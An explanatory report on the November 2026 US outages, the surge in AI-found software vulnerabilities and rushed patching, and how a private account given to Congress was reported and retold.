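# What Congress Was Privately Told About the November 2026 Outages and AI-Found Security Flaws

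## Why so many security patches were being installed in 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American computer systems failed within a week. Millions of people lost access to their Microsoft email, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded aircraft nationwide, payments at JPMorgan Chase ran late, some of Apple's online services stopped working, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, lost an internal network for classified information. On 17 November, The Washington Sun, a newspaper, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately explained the failures to members of Congress. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the account of the newspaper's three unnamed sources, who said that organisations had rushed to fix security flaws found by AI models and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed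 the systems. No organisation mentioned such flaws in its public explanation.

Organisations did have an unusual number of fixes to install, which is easy to check. That story depends on this fact, whether or not it is right about any particular failure.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that an attacker could use to get in or do damage. An AI-found flaw is one that an AI model discovered, regardless of who writes and installs the fix. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or some other fault. Installing a patch on a phone takes a few minutes and a restart, but a bank or government agency has thousands of machines. Some of these are legacy systems, meaning old hardware or software still in daily use. Legacy systems are often hard to change safely because the people who built them have retired or because newer programs depend on their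 quirks.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Finding and fixing a security flaw follows a fairly standard sequence, which The Hacker News (2026) described in a report on OpenAI's work with software maintainers. Someone finds the flaw, confirms that it is real, judges how serious it is and tells the software's maintainers, who write and test a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, which is usually the slowest step.

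One example is a flaw in Java, a programming language and the software that runs programs written in it. Much banking, airline and telephone software depends on Java. Quang Luong, a researcher at the security firm Calif, was examining the free version with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, when he found a fault that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The search took about an hour, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). Building a working demonstration took two more hours, and the AI usage for both cost under $200, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). Calif scored the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10. Oracle, which owns Java, scored it at 8.1, below the 9 required for a "critical" rating.

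People who find security flaws normally keep them private until a patch exists, and AI companies have adopted the same custom. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, covers how the company reports flaws that its AI tools find in other people's software. In the Java case, Calif published its findings on 17 November, the day Oracle released the fix. That fix was part of Oracle's November update, which covered 652 flaws across its products.

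That evening the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, issued an alert telling organisations to install the patch immediately, to start with internet-facing systems, and to search their inventories for every copy of Java, including copies that suppliers had bundled inside other products. The search can be the hard part, because organisations cannot patch copies they do not know about. *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), from the Swedish government's incident-response team, CERT-SE, listed versions of Java from Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and others with the same flaw, and advised operators to look for signs that an intruder had already got in. South Korea issued a similar warning, according to CNA's *US, South Korea advise users to urgently fix flaws in Java* (2026).

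Nobody had reported an attack using the flaw when Otto wrote. Oracle did not release the Java fix until the afternoon of 17 November, so a rush to install it cannot explain anything that broke on earlier days.

### How many flaws, and how many of them matter

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). A year earlier the October figure was about 170, according to Stanciuc, who took it from The Wall Street Journal. Even that was high for the time if Microsoft was then averaging around 100 a month, as *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 alone than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. On 10 November, days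 before most of the outages, it fixed another 1,093, which brought the year's total above 5,100. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many flaws.

The rest of the software industry has followed the same trend, though less steeply. Researchers and companies record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue under CVE numbers (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. A rival count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, but both totals are more than double the 48,150 entries that CVE.ICU counted for all of 2025. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

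Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". His estimate is informed and probably about right, but nobody knows the exact share because people who find flaws don't have to say which tools they used. More searching also produces more poor reports. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports the web programming language PHP, complained in May that maintainers were wasting time on a flood of poor reports that showed signs of careless AI use.

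These totals also make the job of any one organisation look bigger than it is. No bank runs all the software in the catalogue, and Microsoft bundles its fixes, so 1,413 flaws do not require 1,413 separate installations. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has held steady while the total doubled. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra pointed out in October that only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities so far in 2026. He advised security teams to start with those, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026).

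That advice is sensible, but a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, so a security team that waits for the entry may be too late. A team that installs every update at once has less time to test each one with its other software, and an untested update can break a working system. Krebs noted that the giant batches were already straining the teams that do this testing.

### Why waiting became riskier

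A patch helps attackers as well as defenders. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what has changed, and work out where the hole was. Every machine without the patch is then a known target. This used to take skill and time. Google's researchers think that attackers are now using AI to automate the comparison, and that this may be easier for them than hunting for flaws nobody knows about. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. (That is far below 1.4% of the year's total, so Google and VulnCheck are evidently not counting the same thing.)

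Many people wanted to patch faster because attackers could exploit flaws long before organisations fixed them. Reuters' *US officials weigh cutting deadlines to fix digital flaws* reports that the time between the news of a flaw and the first attack has shrunk to hours in some cases. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

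Defenders also could not count on keeping the best tools to themselves. OpenAI had limited its models' cyber abilities to trusted defenders, but other companies then released models with downloadable weights that were only a few months behind, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman conceded. He concluded in *The Defender's Window* that defenders must find and fix their flaws first. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that he thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. If he is right, AI is creating repair work faster than defenders can use it to fix flaws.

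### The pressure on banks and agencies

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, and the similar models that would follow it. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *The AI that found 27-year-old vulnerabilities no human ever caught before* (Angelo, 2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend.

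Mythos had found flaws that were ten or twenty years old in widely used software, and one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be among the most secure. Anthropic gave only selected companies access to the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. JPMorgan Chase was one of the partners, so at least one of the organisations in the outage story had been working with this kind of tool since the spring, though that does not show what the bank was patching in November.

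The CyberWire noted in its digest that week that some experts thought the alarm was overdone. The events of that autumn suggest they were wrong about the general danger, but they were closer to right about Mythos. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's catalogue entries up to 9 November, about half a percent. Most of the entries came from many other people using other tools.

CISA keeps its list of exploited flaws partly so that it can order civilian government agencies to fix them, and the usual deadline was two weeks. On 1 May, Reuters reported that officials were considering cutting it to three days. Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint objected that patches need detailed testing first, and that three days was "simply impossible for some environments".

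CISA settled on something narrower. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, sorts flaws by four questions:

- Does the flaw affect a system that the public internet can reach?
- Are attackers already using it?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give them control of the system?

Agencies must fix a flaw within three days only if it meets all four conditions, and they must then also check whether an intruder got in before the fix. The Java flaw would not have met the conditions on 17 November, because there was no known attack using it. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, still expects three-day deadlines to come up often, and doubts that more than a hundred agencies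 can meet them.

CISA was using the short deadline by the end of the summer. SecurityWeek reported that the agency listed a flaw in an Oracle web server on 24 August and wanted it fixed by 27 August. Oracle had published the patch in January, and attackers had been exploiting the flaw since then, which suggests that an available patch can go uninstalled for months.

The directive can explain the November rush only in part, if at all. It covers civilian agencies, including the FAA, but not the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, or banks, which CISA can only encourage to follow it. It also tells agencies to put off most patches, which is nearly the opposite of installing everything at once. Its timing is suggestive at most. Agencies had 180 days to meet the new timelines, ending on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, gave its suppliers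 the same deadline for matching rules. In mid-November, the agencies and suppliers had less than four weeks left.

### The PHP emergency

The biggest rush to patch that autumn involved PHP, a programming language from the 1990s that runs on web servers, where it collects information and assembles the pages visitors see. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use it. Wikipedia runs on it, as do WordPress and Drupal, two publishing systems popular with governments. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

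AI played a large part in finding the flaws. OpenAI had spent two months leading a coalition of researchers and security companies working on the problem, and the cloud-security firm Wiz said it had found the flaws independently, also with AI. Greig also credits Calif with the discovery. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

PHP's own security team knew about the flaws before AI found them. According to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole impacting wide swaths* (2026), the PHP Foundation admitted that the flaws had been known since at least 2024. The team had drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, and the work stalled because nobody could see a practical way to attack the flaws. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure". According to Wiz, exploiting the flaws took complex technical work, which AI helped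 researchers to do. "AI-found" is therefore a slightly generous label, since AI's contribution was to help show that an old problem was dangerous.

Officials were unusually blunt in telling operators to patch at once or, if they could not, shut their sites down. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reported that the FBI's cyber division joined in the warning and that CISA told organisations to list every system that ran PHP and start with those facing the internet. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), dozens of sites in the United States, Britain and elsewhere went offline for a while, and the disruption reached government services in Britain, Finland and Japan. Operators shut these sites down deliberately because they judged it the lesser risk. Some sites stayed down longer because different software needed different patches,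 and their operators had to wait for the right one and test it.

The work continued into November, and it is the only patching effort that a senior official has linked by name to one of the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that it caused the outage at the NSA, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported.

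## The outages of mid-November and how each organisation explained its own

Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, and the FAA stopped flights the next day. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on Monday 16 November, followed by Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA on Tuesday 17 November. Some organisations explained much more than others. Microsoft eventually released a 15-page report, while the NSA's statement was three sentences long.

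### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November

Microsoft 365 is a bundle of online office services, including Outlook for email, Teams for chat and meetings, OneDrive for files and the AI assistant Copilot. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday (11:20 a.m. in New York) to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report. Most users of Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook, could not open their mailboxes by any method. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to Downdetector, a website that collects such reports, according to Spiker (2026), *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. Incoming email arrived late but was not lost, because Microsoft allowed extra time for delivery, according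 to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

News reports disagree about the date of the outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press on 25 November, put it on 11 November. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026), an earlier story from the same agency, carries a correction saying that it began on Thursday, 12 November. Microsoft's final report confirms the later date. Time zones cannot explain the difference, since it was already Thursday morning across the mainland United States when the outage began. The error may have arisen because some of the gateway's servers went out of service on the 11th, before the failure.

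Microsoft gave customers a preliminary report on 15 November. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, agents and platform, posted a shorter version on X the next day, and the final report followed on 20 November. The company gave the same root cause each time. (The root cause of a failure is the underlying fault that made it possible, while the trigger is the event that set it off.)

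Connections to Exchange Online pass through servers that Microsoft calls the networking gateway. In July the company began installing a change to Windows that it had written only for those servers. The change contained a latent defect, a fault that goes unnoticed until a later change or load exposes it.

The defect involved locks, which programs use to make other tasks wait while one task alters shared data. Under heavy load, too many tasks competed for a lock inside a Windows process, using up the server's processor time and memory until it stopped responding, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The problem was worse on newer machines, whose extra processor cores let them run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the change under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and with a different mix of traffic. The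 change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Three conditions coincided on 12 November to trigger the defect:

- About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic switched from another gateway to the one that Exchange Online uses. Such switches are routine.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity had been out of service since Wednesday.
- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

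With 14% of the capacity missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. Lamanna said the service had enough spare capacity that this alone would have done no harm. But once some servers locked up, an automatic safety mechanism moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, the rest would have faced about five times their usual load. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not, and Microsoft had not explained why in its preliminary report.

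Getting the servers back took most of a day. Waiting traffic overloaded each one as soon as it restarted, and Microsoft's automated recovery tools could not handle a failure this broad. Its usual methods for undoing a change quickly did not help because the faulty code was months old. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage started. They took servers out of service in batches, changed the code and brought them back, starting in Asia-Pacific and then moving to Europe. Other services, such as OneDrive, had recovered earlier by moving to different infrastructure, but Exchange Online was too large to do the same.

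Microsoft changed one detail between its two reports. In the preliminary version, it attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue on 11 November. In the summary of its *Post Incident Report* (2026), it attributed the loss to "planned maintenance" without saying what kind. Maintenance can include installing security patches, and 11 November was the day after Microsoft's monthly patch release. This is weak evidence that patching was involved, though, since companies take servers out of service for many other reasons.

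Microsoft called the July change a fix but did not say what it was meant to fix, Grantham-Philips and colleagues noted, and a press contact had nothing to add when they asked. The change could have removed a security flaw, perhaps even one found by AI, or dealt with a routine problem such as slow connections. Either way, it passed load testing and ran for three months, so it is a poor example of a hurried November patch.

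Microsoft also said that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". People had reason to ask, given how much software AI now writes and operates. But the denial is only about the cause of the failure, and leaves open whether an AI model had found whatever problem the July change was supposed to fix.

### The FAA ground stop, 13 November

While Microsoft was still restoring email on Friday, a fault in the FAA's network led the agency to order a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that the order lasted more than four hours and was the longest of its kind in 25 years. The only obvious comparison is the shutdown of September 2001. Airlines cancelled and delayed many flights, and passengers were still affected over the weekend.

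The following Tuesday, the FAA paused the installation of new routers linked to the ground stop, according to the Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). Routers direct data between the parts of a network, and these were made by Juniper, a networking equipment manufacturer. The agency was therefore replacing hardware rather than patching software, although either can bring down a working network. The Associated Press also described the failure that week as a "system overload". The two descriptions are compatible, since a faulty or badly configured router can flood a network with traffic, but the root cause remained unclear. The FAA did not give detailed findings until December.

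### JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines, 16 November

On Monday, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their accounts, withdrawing money and completing transactions. The outage lasted for hours, and the bank's systems were coming back online that evening, according to *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026). Some customers saw a message telling them to try again later.

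Joe Evangelisti, the bank's spokesman, blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said "it is not cyber-related". His wording is relevant because bankers were reportedly among those who gave Congress the private account.

"On-premise" means that the bank runs the equipment itself instead of renting computing power from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Evangelisti was therefore placing the fault inside JPMorgan, which makes it unlikely that Monday's trouble was a late effect of Microsoft's outage. A "hardware system" can have a "software bug" because large machines depend on software of their own. A storage unit that holds account records has built-in programs that decide where to put data and what to do when a disk fails, and a network switch has built-in programs too. A mistake in those programs can stop the machine even if every physical part is sound.

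Evangelisti did not say what the machine did, who made it, how old the bug was or what had triggered it. Without knowing the trigger, nobody outside the bank can tell whether a new patch introduced the bug, a restart after patching exposed an old one, or patching had nothing to do with it.

The phrase "not cyber-related" also leaves the question open. Bank spokesmen usually mean that no attacker was involved, which is what customers most want to know. A bank that broke its own machine while repairing a security flaw could truthfully say the same, although some people would call that work "cyber" too. JPMorgan's public explanation and the private account can therefore both be true, but this is only weak support for the private account, because such a general statement would be compatible with almost any internal fault.

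Customers of other banks noticed the trouble because both banks have to process a payment between them. Thousands of people reported problems at several large banks and with Zelle, a service for sending money to friends and family almost instantly. If a U.S. Bank customer sends money to someone at Chase and Chase fails to process it, the payment may be delayed even though U.S. Bank handled it correctly. To the customer, this looks like a fault at U.S. Bank or Zelle.

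The companies involved gave matching accounts to Bussewitz and Sweet. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected but Zelle payments to or from other institutions might be late. Early Warning Services, which owns Zelle and is itself owned by JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and others, said the Zelle network was fully operational and pointed to a problem at the banks. Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own banking services. Evangelisti said the problem was Chase's alone and "not a systemic issue", and that other banks' transactions were slow only when they involved Chase.

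That agreement is useful evidence, because if hurried patching had been overwhelming systems across Wall Street that day, we might expect more than one bank to have had an outage. Other banks may have had smaller failures that customers never noticed, and a single outage at a bank as large as JPMorgan would give executives at its competitors plenty to discuss with Congress.

United Airlines had an internal system outage on the same Monday. It lasted an hour and a half and delayed departing flights, according to the Associated Press. United said it had resolved the problem, but the news reports give no cause. The outage came three days after the ground stop, just after a weekend of disruption for airlines, but nothing United is reported to have said connects the two.

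### Apple and Marriott, 17 November

On Tuesday, Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare, the company's support and repair service, stopped working for a time. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Apple acknowledged on its system status page that these were full outages and that they followed an internal update, meaning a change to Apple's own systems rather than to customers' devices. Apple did not say whether the update was a security patch, a new feature or something else. Of the companies' explanations, this one comes closest to the private account, because Apple said a recent change came just before the failure. However, companies like Apple update their systems constantly, and most of those updates have nothing to do with security.

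Marriott's problem was smaller. Guests had difficulty signing in to its website and app, which Marriott blamed on a "technical issue", a term too general to identify the cause.

### The NSA's classified network, from 17 November

CNN was first to report, on Tuesday, that NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, had failed. *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say* (Bertrand, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter. A defence official confirmed the disruption to Tucker and Toropin, who described the network as offline.

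Martin Matishak of The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gave a milder account in *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (2026). One of his sources said that the network was working intermittently and had not shut down completely. The NSA had told employees to arrive at its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, in stages, to keep tens of thousands of people from logging in at the same time in the morning. On Wednesday a source told Matishak that logging in strained the system more than anything else.

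This probably explains the disagreement. To an employee who cannot log in, the network is down, even if a colleague who logged in an hour earlier can still use it. "Intermittent" better describes the network as a whole, because the practical reason Matishak's source gave for the staggered arrivals makes sense only if some people could log in.

The NSA said it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". It acknowledged that this had affected some internal systems, but said that "mission-critical capabilities remain fully operational" and that its infrastructure had several layers of backup. Engineers use "degradation" to describe a system that works badly but has not stopped, so the statement is consistent with the account from Matishak's source. EconoTimes' *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (2026) pointed out that the agency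 did not name NSANet, give a technical cause or mention a cyberattack.

The phrase "routine maintenance" could include patching, which is among the most routine kinds. EconoTimes noted that people familiar with the issue had told both CBS News and The Wall Street Journal that software patching was involved. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that one source also backed Jay Clayton's statement that the PHP patching had caused the outage. The evidence that patching played a part is much better for the NSA than for JPMorgan, because it comes from a named official and from several unnamed people speaking to different news outlets, although some of those people may have been repeating one another.

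The words "scheduled" and "routine" fit less well with the claim that the agency was rushing. An agency can schedule urgent work, and a press office may prefer calm wording, but nothing in the NSA's statement suggests hurry. The agency also did not mention AI. Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was still unknown whether an AI model or a person had found the flaw behind the maintenance. That question has no simple answer for the PHP flaws, because people and AI both helped find them.

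Another of Matishak's sources said that NSANet had been unstable for weeks and that employees were frustrated with it. If so, Tuesday's maintenance may have caused an already weak network to fail. The patching itself could also have caused the instability, since the PHP fixes had been available for almost four weeks by then.

The disruption lasted longer than "temporary" might suggest. By Tuesday evening the NSA had closed its campus to most employees, Matishak reported. Late that night it told non-essential staff to come in at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, then moved the time to the afternoon. The cafeteria and the campus Starbucks stayed shut. A source guessed that full restoration might take another day or two, but insisted that classified national security work was continuing unimpeded. EconoTimes, however, cited a CNN report that employees had returned to their usual schedule on Tuesday. Matishak's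 account is safer to follow because it is later and much more specific. The NSA had not confirmed a date for full restoration when EconoTimes wrote.

Backup centres around the country were expected to take over some of the work, including intelligence collection. The agency had a worse outage in 2000, when a computer failure lasted three days and reportedly took thousands of hours of staff time and $1.5 million to repair. In 2013 officials blamed an outage of the NSA's public website on a scheduled update, and the agency gave a similar explanation in November 2026.

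### Who denied a cyberattack, and who would not say more

Microsoft, JPMorgan, United, Apple and Marriott all said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. The federal government said the same about the outages at the FAA and the NSA. The NSA's own statement contained no such denial, but two US officials told CBS News that they had seen no evidence of an attack as of noon on Tuesday (*NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say*, 2026).

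An attacker did breach a CIA system that month, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press on 24 November. The agency uses the system, which is unclassified, to analyse publicly available information. Nobody has publicly connected the breach to the outages.

When the Associated Press emailed the companies the week after the first failures, Microsoft's press contact had no further information to share immediately, and the others did not comment further. The NSA did not immediately respond to Matishak on either day. By the end of November, Microsoft was the only one of these organisations that had publicly explained its failure in enough detail for an outsider to follow it from root cause to recovery.

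## What The Washington Sun reported on 17 November

Washington Sun reporter Jeff Stein published the private account in the paper's technology section on the evening of Tuesday 17 November, while NSA employees were still having trouble with NSANet. The story had very little technical detail, but it drew attention because it offered a single explanation for several failures that the organisations involved had explained separately or hardly at all.

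### What Stein's sources told the paper

Slashdot, a technology site where readers submit and discuss news, published a long extract the next day in *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). Stein attributed the private account to Wall Street executives and the NSA, citing three sources "familiar with the private conversations".

Stanciuc, who summarised the story for the technology site The Next Web, also reported that the AI models that found the flaws are now used by banks and agencies on their own systems, and that those organisations felt they had to hurry because they knew attackers had similar tools. That description suits JPMorgan, which had access to Mythos, better than the NSA. If Jay Clayton is right that the NSA was patching PHP, the agency was repairing flaws that outsiders had studied in public software, whatever models it runs on its own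 network.

The only person Stein quoted about the conversations was a congressional official "briefed on the matter". The official said that AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities", which made patching more urgent, and that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". It is unclear what "the system" means, and an engineer would look for different evidence depending on the answer. The official may have meant the computers, which slowed down or crashed. But a bank also has a system for testing and approving changes, and putting too many patches through that would more likely lead someone to install a bad one.

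The story is weakest on the nationwide flight halt, which Stein named together with the failures at banks and the NSA. Bankers and NSA officials can explain their own outages, but neither group runs the FAA's network, and nobody from the FAA or an airline is among the people who reportedly spoke to Congress. NSA officials advise other parts of the government on security, so they may have heard something about the halt, but it would have been secondhand.

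The story then contrasted the private account with the organisations' public explanations, which were a software bug at JPMorgan and "scheduled routine maintenance" at the NSA. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Robert McMillan of The Wall Street Journal reported that most of the affected organisations blamed failed system upgrades, according to Stanciuc, and installing a patch is one kind of upgrade. The private account adds a reason for the upgrades and for rushing them.

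Stein also quoted two named people, but neither is a further source for the conversations. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had told CNBC that organisations were putting "new technology on top of really old computer systems". Mullin did not mention patches or AI in that quote, which would describe the FAA's new routers at least as well as a security fix. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy campaign group, was reacting to the news. Calvin found it partly reassuring because it meant nobody had attacked the systems, but was worried that critical infrastructure depends on legacy systems with large vulnerabilities. Calvin added that more advanced models will keep finding flaws, so updating these systems will not be a "one and done thing".

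### How much the sources could know

Newspapers use "familiar with" both for people who attended a meeting and for people who heard about it afterwards, and Stein's congressional official could be either. The quotation is second-hand in both cases, because the official was describing what banks and agencies were doing to their own computers.

The full chain is probably longer. An engineer at a bank tells a manager what seems to have gone wrong, an executive hears a summary and repeats it to a member of Congress, and the member or an aide tells the official, who tells Stein. "We were patching when it broke" can easily become "the patching broke it" without anyone lying.

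Three sources are much better than one if they learned of the matter separately, but Stein did not say where the other two work. If all three work in Congress and heard the same executive, they can confirm what the executive said but not whether it was true. A source in a bank's technology department would be better evidence on that question than any number of congressional aides.

The headline also differs from the text in calling the speakers "Bank CEOs". The text calls them "Wall Street executives", a much larger group that could include a bank's head of technology or its chief lobbyist. The text's wording is safer to repeat, and it doesn't necessarily make the account less reliable, because a head of technology would be a better witness to the cause than most chief executives.

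The speakers also had very little time to find out what had happened. JPMorgan's outage was on Monday, the NSA's became public on Tuesday, and Stein's story appeared that evening. Unless the conversations were about earlier trouble, the NSA was explaining a failure it had not yet fixed. Its network appeared to be working again only by 20 November, according to people familiar with it cited in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Microsoft took three days to produce even a preliminary report on its own outage.

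The early account still has some value. An organisation usually knows within minutes what it changed the night before. If the NSA had just installed a batch of patches, its managers would have suspected them immediately, and such suspicions are often right, though proving them takes longer.

The speakers' motives give reasons both to believe and to doubt their explanation. A bank that blames its own patching admits that it broke its own systems, and people rarely make up embarrassing explanations. But this was about the least embarrassing admission available. The Treasury had warned the banks about AI-found flaws in April, so an executive could present the outage as a result of taking that warning seriously. Admitting that old equipment had failed for unknown reasons would have looked much worse.

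Neither Slashdot's extract nor the reporters who retold the story identify:

- the banks whose executives spoke, or whether JPMorgan was one of them
- the members of Congress who listened, or their committees
- the dates and the setting, which could have been anything from a classified session to a phone call
- the flaws, the patches, or the AI models that found the flaws
- the particular machines that the patches overwhelmed

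The most serious omission is the names of the executives' banks. Only people at JPMorgan, or perhaps at the company that supplied the faulty machine, could know first-hand why Chase customers could not reach their accounts. If the executives came from other banks, they may have been describing smaller problems of their own or repeating industry talk about JPMorgan. The name of even one flaw would also help, because anyone could then look up who found it and when the patch came out.

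### AI as finder, author or culprit

The phrase "AI-driven patches" in the headline can mean either patches that people hurried to install because AI had found the flaws, or patches that AI wrote. Stein's text supports only the first meaning. Within ten minutes, the first commenter on Slashdot took up the second, writing "I suspect the larger issue is AI-generated patches", but gave no evidence.

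The only role Stein reported for AI was finding the flaws. Many readers confused this with two separate claims, that AI wrote the patches and that AI caused the outages.

AI could have written some of the patches. Programmers use it for much of their work, and nobody has said they avoided it for these. In *'A failure of implementation'*, published by Fortune on 18 November, Forlini (2026) raised the possibility that an AI tool had recommended changes in bulk and that a person had approved them without proper checks. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The worry is sensible, but Shah was speaking generally, and the article gives no reason to think Shah knew how the NSA or any bank had prepared its patches.

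The claim that AI caused the outages is harder to assess because people mean different things by it. They may mean that an attacker used AI to break in, or that an AI agent with control over a network shut it down by mistake. Or they may mean only that AI found a flaw, which led to a patch, which in turn led to the outages.

In that last sense the claim follows from Stein's story, but it is a strange way to talk about causes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that the patching was like road maintenance, where closing a cracked bridge for repairs disrupts traffic but a collapse would be worse. Hardly any drivers stuck in that traffic would say that the inspector who found the crack had caused the jam. They would be more likely to ask why the road crew had closed every lane at once.

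Most people who read that AI caused the outages will imagine something more sinister, and some journalists encouraged them to. A Fortune headline on 17 November, the day before Forlini's more careful article, described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to such claims two days later, saying there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*).

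Each claim also calls for a different remedy. If staff installed too many patches with too little testing, they need more time or better ways to test. If AI wrote faulty patches, somebody has to review its code more carefully. Neither remedy would stop an attacker using AI, and in that case slowing patching would make things worse.

### How the story changed as others retold it

*Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026), the Daily Mail's version, made the conversations sound grander by changing Stein's "private conversations" to "secret briefings" and the NSA to "America's top spies". In Washington, a secret briefing usually means a classified one, held in a guarded room with a list of who attended. A private conversation can be as informal as a banker phoning a senator. Stein's text doesn't show which kind took place.

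Ibbetson also listed Microsoft's outage among the failures that the private account was supposed to explain. Stein's story named the flight halt, the banks and the NSA, but not Microsoft. Microsoft has traced its outage to a change made in July, so a reader of the Mail could think that bankers and intelligence officials had contradicted the company's engineers about the cause.

The Mail then contrasted the private account with the administration's insistence that no hackers were involved, as though officials were saying one thing in public and another "behind closed doors". The two accounts are consistent about hackers, since an organisation that breaks its own network while patching it has not been attacked. They are in tension over whether the outages were linked, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no reason to think they were, but that depends on what counts as a link. Two banks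 that each install a bad patch under the same pressure have something in common, even though neither caused the other's outage.

Futurism, a technology news site, went further in its headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). "Admit" implies that the explanation is settled and that the banks and the NSA had confessed, though they had said nothing of the kind in public. Tangermann was much more cautious in the article, where he wrote that there was "nuance in exactly how" AI had played a role. But he also described the updates as "designed to thwart future attacks by AI", which makes AI the attacker. Stein's sources described AI mainly as the finder of the flaws, though attackers might use similar tools.

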